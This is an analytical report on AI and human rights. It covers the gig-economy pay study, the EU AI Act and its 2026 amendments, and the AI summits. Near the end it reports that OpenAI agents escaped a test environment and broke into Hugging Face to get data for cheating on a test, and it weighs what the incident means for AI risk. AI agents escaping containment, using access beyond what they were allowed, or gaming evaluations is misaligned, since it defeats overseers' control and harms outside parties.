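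The exemptions that states give their armed forces are a more serious problem for her argument. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act excludes military uses. Humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but it governs how they fight much more than what a software company may sell them. Google's weapons pledge therefore covered decisions that the AI Act does not regulate. The case for replacing promises with law is stronger for surveillance, which the Act does restrict.

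Google's argument about democracies also has some merit. A democratic state may lawfully defend itself, and if careful companies refuse to help, it may turn to less careful suppliers. This is a reason to reconsider a blanket refusal to work on weapons. It does not explain why Google also dropped its promises not to build surveillance that violates accepted norms or technology whose purpose contravenes human rights, because a democracy should need neither.

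### Software as a manager

In her 2023 interview, Bacciarelli discussed pay only in connection with data labelling. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examines algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work, set pay, rate workers and dismiss them. Human Rights Watch lists the study on Bacciarelli's staff page, but Lena Simet and Amos Toh researched and wrote it. According to the acknowledgments, Bacciarelli provided research and editorial guidance and contributed to the writing.

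The study covers Amazon Flex, DoorDash, Favor, Instacart, Lyft, Shipt and Uber. Researchers interviewed 95 workers in 13 US states, 65 of them in Texas, and surveyed 127 workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. The companies treat these workers as independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance.

All the companies except Amazon Flex, which pays a flat hourly rate, set pay using formulas that workers cannot fully see. Uber used to pay drivers fixed rates for time and distance, but in 2022 it introduced a system that also weighs factors such as demand at the destination. It refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of factors. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, used to pay $5 an order plus 7.5% of its value, but now bases pay on an estimate of the effort each order will take. Researchers at Columbia University have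 warned that such systems could learn the lowest pay each worker will accept and tailor offers to it. The study shows that companies collect data that would make this possible, but not that they do it.

Ratings affect how much work people receive. Shipt averages a worker's last 50 customer ratings and offers the best orders to those with the highest scores. One worker in Michigan said her offers fell sharply after two customers gave her four stars out of five.

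Companies can also suspend or dismiss workers by deactivating their accounts, often through a largely automated process. Of the 127 people surveyed, 40 had experienced this, and nearly half of those 40 said the company later cleared them. Favor deactivated one worker for supposedly failing to make a delivery. It reinstated her a week later, after she sent photographs and location data, but by then she had fallen behind on rent. Six of the seven companies also use facial verification to check who is logging in. A British union has documented at least 35 Uber drivers who lost access to their accounts, apparently because this software failed to recognise them. Amazon told Human Rights Watch that a human is always involved before it dismisses a Flex courier.

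### How the study calculated hourly pay

The study's best-known finding is that the Texas workers earned $5.12 an hour, nearly 30% below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Human Rights Watch divided what the apps paid, including tips, by all the hours worked, counting time spent waiting for orders, which was about 40% of the total. It then deducted the cost of running a car, at the IRS rate of 62.5 cents a mile, and the cost of benefits an employer would typically provide.

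| Step | Amount per hour |
|---|---|
| Pay from the apps, including tips | $16.90 |
| Vehicle costs | −$9.37 |
| Pay after vehicle costs | $7.53 |
| Employer benefits | −$2.41 |
| Final figure | $5.12 |

Counting waiting time is reasonable because a driver waiting for a job is available to the company. It also makes a large difference to hourly pay. One Instacart worker in Houston kept records for 126 weeks. Before expenses, she made $25.84 for each hour of shopping and delivery, but $14.89 an hour once she included waiting.

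The last deduction is more debatable because it includes benefits such as health insurance and retirement plans, which US law does not require every employer to provide and which many minimum-wage employees lack. Deducting only the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, 7.65% of wages, would leave about $7 an hour, just under the minimum. The result also depends on the estimate of vehicle costs. Workers reported spending nearly half their pay on expenses, which would leave at least $8.45 an hour before deducting benefits, but their estimates omitted depreciation and some repairs. The evidence that these workers earned little is therefore stronger than the evidence that they earned 30% less than the minimum wage.

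The sample also limits the findings. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' campaign group, recruited participants through social media and at places where workers gather. Of the 476 people who answered at least one question, Human Rights Watch kept 127 after removing ineligible and fraudulent responses and outliers. Drivers with complaints may have been more willing to take part, and nobody checked their reported earnings against company records. The researchers say the results do not represent all platform workers in Texas. Human Rights Watch also describes $5.12 as a median in one place and an average in another, and the two can differ considerably in a small sample.

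A survey like this can show how the systems affect people and which problems deserve investigation, but not the typical wage or the share of dismissals that are mistaken. Larger studies cited in the report suggest that low pay is common but varies by place. New York City's government surveyed 7,956 food delivery workers and found that they earned $11.12 an hour after expenses, when the minimum wage was $15. In Minnesota, drivers earned $14.48, more than the state minimum but less than the higher city minimum. The companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing their pay data, but none supplied the figures Human Rights Watch requested.

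### Recommendations and the flexibility argument

Human Rights Watch wants US law to presume that platform workers are employees. To rebut this, a company would have to show that a worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent trade. The organisation also calls for bans on algorithms that continually change pay, the use of customer ratings to assign work, and fully automated deactivation. For less dangerous systems, it recommends impact assessments, audits and ways for workers to get redress. It also wants companies to use fixed pay formulas and explain each deactivation in writing.

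The ban on automated deactivation is the easiest to justify, because a mistake can cost someone a week's income and a human review costs the company little. Banning variable pay is a harder trade-off, because higher rates at busy times can attract drivers to where passengers need them. A fixed formula would make earnings predictable but lose some of that benefit.

In response to the study, Lyft said that app-based work offers "uniquely flexible work opportunities" and that it lets people fit work around other commitments. Amazon met the researchers and sent written clarifications. The other five companies did not reply to the final request for comment. None of the seven said whether it had assessed the effects of its algorithms on workers, although the UN Guiding Principles call for human rights due diligence.

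An hourly wage figure leaves out the benefit of flexibility. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of current or recent platform workers said that controlling their own schedule was a major reason for doing the work. Human Rights Watch did not ask its Texas respondents why they did the work. It argued in *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* (2026) that people who choose when to log on still need protection from poverty wages, arbitrary dismissal and the cost of injuries at work.

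New York City has provided part of that protection without changing workers' legal status. In 2024 it raised the minimum pay for app-based restaurant delivery workers, who remained contractors, to $19.56 an hour before tips and expenses. The flexibility argument is therefore weak against a pay floor but stronger against full employee status, which could lead companies to schedule shifts and limit how many people may log on.

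Human Rights Watch published its reply in June 2026, during the final talks on a binding global standard for platform work at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. It wanted the treaty to presume that workers are employees where companies exercise an employer's power, and to let workers challenge algorithmic decisions about pay, ratings and access to work. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive already contained similar rules, including a presumption of employment and a requirement for human oversight of dismissals. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law.

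## The EU AI Act and the international AI summits, 2021 to 2026

Bacciarelli argues against relying on company promises, and the EU AI Act is the main test so far of what a binding law on AI can achieve. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In her 2023 interview, while the Act was still being negotiated, Bacciarelli reserved judgement on whether it would go far enough. Human Rights Watch made its demands on the Act jointly with other organisations, so they are best read as the coalition's position rather than hers.

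### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI as their likely harm increases, and it bans some outright. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the banned uses as manipulative, exploitative, or forms of social control and surveillance, and dates the first bans to 2 February 2025. One ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers software that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

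High-risk systems, the next category, are legal only if their providers and users meet set safeguards. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or because people use it in an area listed in Annex III of the Act. These areas include hiring, education, policing, migration, public benefits and the courts. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it.

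There is a way out of the Annex III category, which European Commission's *Article 6* sets out. A provider may decide that its own system poses no significant risk if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them
- prepares material for someone else's assessment

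A provider cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people. A program that sorts job applications by file format could qualify, but not one that ranks the applicants. The provider must record its reasoning before selling the system and enter the system in a public EU database, but no authority has to approve the decision first.

The profiling rule narrows this exemption. Risk scores for defendants and fraud scores for benefit claimants evaluate individuals, so they should remain high-risk. The rule is weaker in borderline cases, because the provider also decides whether its product counts as profiling, and that decision stands until an authority asks to see the reasoning.

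### What rights groups asked for and what they got

Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People’s Rights* (2023) reproduces a statement that the organisation and 149 others addressed to the EU's negotiators in July 2023. The coalition wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places, which means recognising people at a distance by their face or another physical trait.

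The final Act bans only live identification for law enforcement, and SAIG's *Artikel 5 verboden AI praktijken* lists three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of serious crimes, to prevent a specific and serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority. The Act classifies searching recorded footage afterwards as high-risk but allows it. These conditions limit the kind of police discretion that the Court of Appeal criticised in Britain, but the objection to mass identification remains.

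The coalition did get a ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The argument is now about which systems count as social scoring. Amnesty International's *EU Simplification* (2025) argues that the ban should cover welfare systems like Denmark's. A government could reply that checking benefit claims for fraud is a legitimate aim. The answer would then depend on whether the checks are proportionate, the same question that COMPAS raises under human rights law.

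Migrants gained less from the Act, which classes many border and asylum systems as high-risk but bans none of them specifically. Its ban on emotion recognition, software said to read feelings from a face or voice, applies to workplaces and schools but not to border guards or police. Authorities also register their policing and migration systems in a non-public part of the database, so outsiders will find it hardest to check the systems used on people with the least power to complain.

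The coalition had asked for impact assessments during development as well as before use. The Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only before use, and mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, insurers, and banks that score credit. Most private employers are exempt, even when they use high-risk software to hire or dismiss people. People can complain to a regulator, and can ask for an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but the Act itself gives them no right to compensation.

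The Act does not apply to systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that uses the same software against ordinary crime must comply. But governments largely decide what counts as national security, and the regulators who enforce the Act cannot inspect exempt systems.

In *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Aszódi (2024) compared the final law with the coalition's demands and found many missed opportunities. That is a fair description of the bans, but the coalition did better on procedure, since public bodies will have to assess and document systems that they could previously use without telling anyone.

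### The AI Omnibus

Most of those procedures have not yet taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, and negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, according to its *Timeline*. It became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and entered into force on 27 July.

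| Rule | Original start | Start after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI sexual images made without consent, and on AI child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the Annex III areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

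The case for delay is mainly practical. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that turn general duties, such as adequate accuracy, into requirements an engineer can test. Many member states had also not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to pay for compliance without knowing what it required, and small firms can least afford to do so. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, said in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* that the changes would provide "greater legal certainty". Several groups in Parliament wanted to go further, and the conservative ECR group said it would abstain because the package did too little to simplify the law.

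*The AI Omnibus* (2026) makes the fullest case against the package. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, wrote it with Amnesty, Access Now and others, and called on Parliament to reject the package. They argued that the Commission should have dealt with late standards by issuing guidance and funding regulators. They also objected that the Commission had relied heavily on discussions with industry and produced no robust impact assessment. In their view, companies now know they can get a law they dislike reopened before it applies.

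The late standards justify some delay, since a regulator can hardly punish a company for failing to meet standards that nobody has written, but they do not justify everything else in the package. High-risk systems already on the market before the new deadline are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, and if a single unit is sold before the deadline, every later unit of the same model is exempt too. A company could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, so the exemption matters most in private workplaces.

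The change to registration is also hard to explain by the delay in standards. The Commission had proposed that providers who exempt their own systems should no longer have to register them. The negotiators kept the duty but removed two entries from the public record, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where it sells the system. The provider must still name the condition it relies on. It has to write the summary for its own files anyway, so leaving it out of the public record saves the provider very little and makes it much harder for a journalist or campaign group to spot a doubtful claim.

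EDRi's objection to the new rules on sensitive data is weaker. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. The AI Omnibus extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems and to the makers and users of other AI. EDRi fears that sensitive data will become a routine part of AI development, but nobody can compare a tool's error rates for Black and white people without some record of who is Black or white. The disputes over COMPAS and facial recognition both depended on such comparisons. The law requires organisations to show that no other data would do, to keep the data from third parties and to delete it afterwards, though whether these safeguards are enough will depend on enforcement.

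The new prohibitions followed a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. They apply to systems built to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and to systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. EDRi accepted that the harm is severe but feared a broad ban would lead companies to remove lawful material, including sex education. The final text reduces that risk by covering only realistic images and not holding providers responsible for misuse that requires significant technical modification. Even left-wing and Green members who opposed reopening the Act welcomed this part.

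As of December 2026, the prohibitions apply but the high-risk duties do not, so nobody can yet say whether those duties protect people in practice. Bacciarelli's question from 2023 is still unanswered.

### The summits at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

While the EU was writing its law, governments also discussed AI at a series of international summits. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government reported that participants had reached an initial shared understanding of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and its risks. The EU and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*).

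Before the summit opened, Damini Satija, who headed Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, urged the government not to be "led by speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" (*Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms*, 2023). Afterwards, Amnesty welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's references to rights but called them lip service (*AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*). The signatories had agreed that human rights, fairness, privacy and bias all needed attention, in a passage quoted in *After the Summit* (2023). Amnesty complained that they had not mentioned their existing obligations under international human rights law. The complaint is reasonable, because a government can recognise a problem without accepting a duty to solve it. The Toronto drafters preferred law to ethical principles for the same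 reason.

After a second summit in Seoul in 2024, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records participants from more than 100 countries, including companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its priorities included the public interest and narrowing digital divides. *AI Action Summit*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, lists China, Germany, Japan and Brazil among the signatories, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. TEDIC called the statement weak because it contained no concrete provisions for regulation.

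By then, rights groups were more worried about deregulation than about talk of extinction. ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* (2025) describes an event dominated by investment announcements and an uncritical embrace of AI. Google had dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance the week before the summit, and Access Now's *AI Action Summit* cites this as evidence that the world needs binding rules. An article in the Indian news outlet The Wire called it alarming that India had been chosen as the next host, citing what it described as the country's record of abusing AI.

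India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Virginia Dignum and Jeanna Matthews, of the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council, hosted a session there on going beyond technical safety, which took up an argument close to that of the rights groups. According to Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), the central claim was that AI systems also fail because of the institutions and economies in which people use them. Lourino Chemane of Mozambique argued that governance should put human and social protection first. The panel discussion did not commit any government to anything.

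The change between Bletchley and Paris is relevant to Amnesty's complaint about existential threats. If talk of catastrophe had been the main reason human rights were off the agenda, governments should have paid more attention to rights once they talked about catastrophe less. In Paris, they focused on investment and competition instead. One summit is limited evidence, but it suggests that commercial pressure was at least as much of an obstacle.

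### Present harm and catastrophic risk

People who want governments to put present harms first can point to people who have already been harmed. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch joined 86 other organisations in telling the US Congress that the risks of AI "are not theoretical". Hiring software had created barriers for disabled applicants, and police had arrested people, most of them Black, because of false facial recognition matches. Legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so attention to a possible disaster can leave less of both for people who already need a remedy.

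Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that if experts treat risk as a property of a model, the solution looks technical, and the companies that built the model end up managing it. Questions about who is liable, and how an injured person can get redress, then receive less attention. Their main example is a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on the test. Reporters wrote about a rogue AI, but Domino and Weedon point out that an August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, described several human decisions about design and configuration that contributed to the break-in. They add that an OpenAI team had noticed in May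 that an agent from the experiment was on the internet.

Those who worry about loss of control see the same break-in as proof that the danger has already arrived. Domino and Weedon note that Hugging Face called it an agent-driven intrusion. The agents had escaped from a leading AI company's test environment. More capable agents that behaved this way could do damage that no court could repair, and a system of complaints and compensation works only if people are still able to use it. This too is a human rights argument, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects the right to life.

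The break-in supports part of each case. OpenAI made decisions for which a regulator or court can hold it responsible, and calling the agents rogue should not obscure that. But human mistakes in designing the test do not make the agents' behaviour less dangerous, since companies will keep making mistakes. The incident is limited as evidence because it took place during a test of hacking ability, where attempts at hacking are less surprising than in ordinary use, and it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

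People focused on AI's present harms and people focused on extinction risk have no good reason to trust companies to police themselves, and many in both groups want binding rules and outside scrutiny. Bacciarelli's 2023 proposals would be useful against either kind of harm, but they do not amount to a view on extinction risk. The AI Act already addresses both concerns to some extent. It sets rules for AI in hiring, policing and welfare, and it requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

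The remaining disagreement is largely about what inspectors should look for and who should pay for the work. A laboratory test can show whether AI agents can escape their controls, but finding out whether a welfare agency wrongly flags disabled claimants takes a separate audit of the agency's decisions. A regulator without enough staff to do both has to choose, and the choice depends on how it weighs harm it can count now against a much larger harm whose probability nobody knows.
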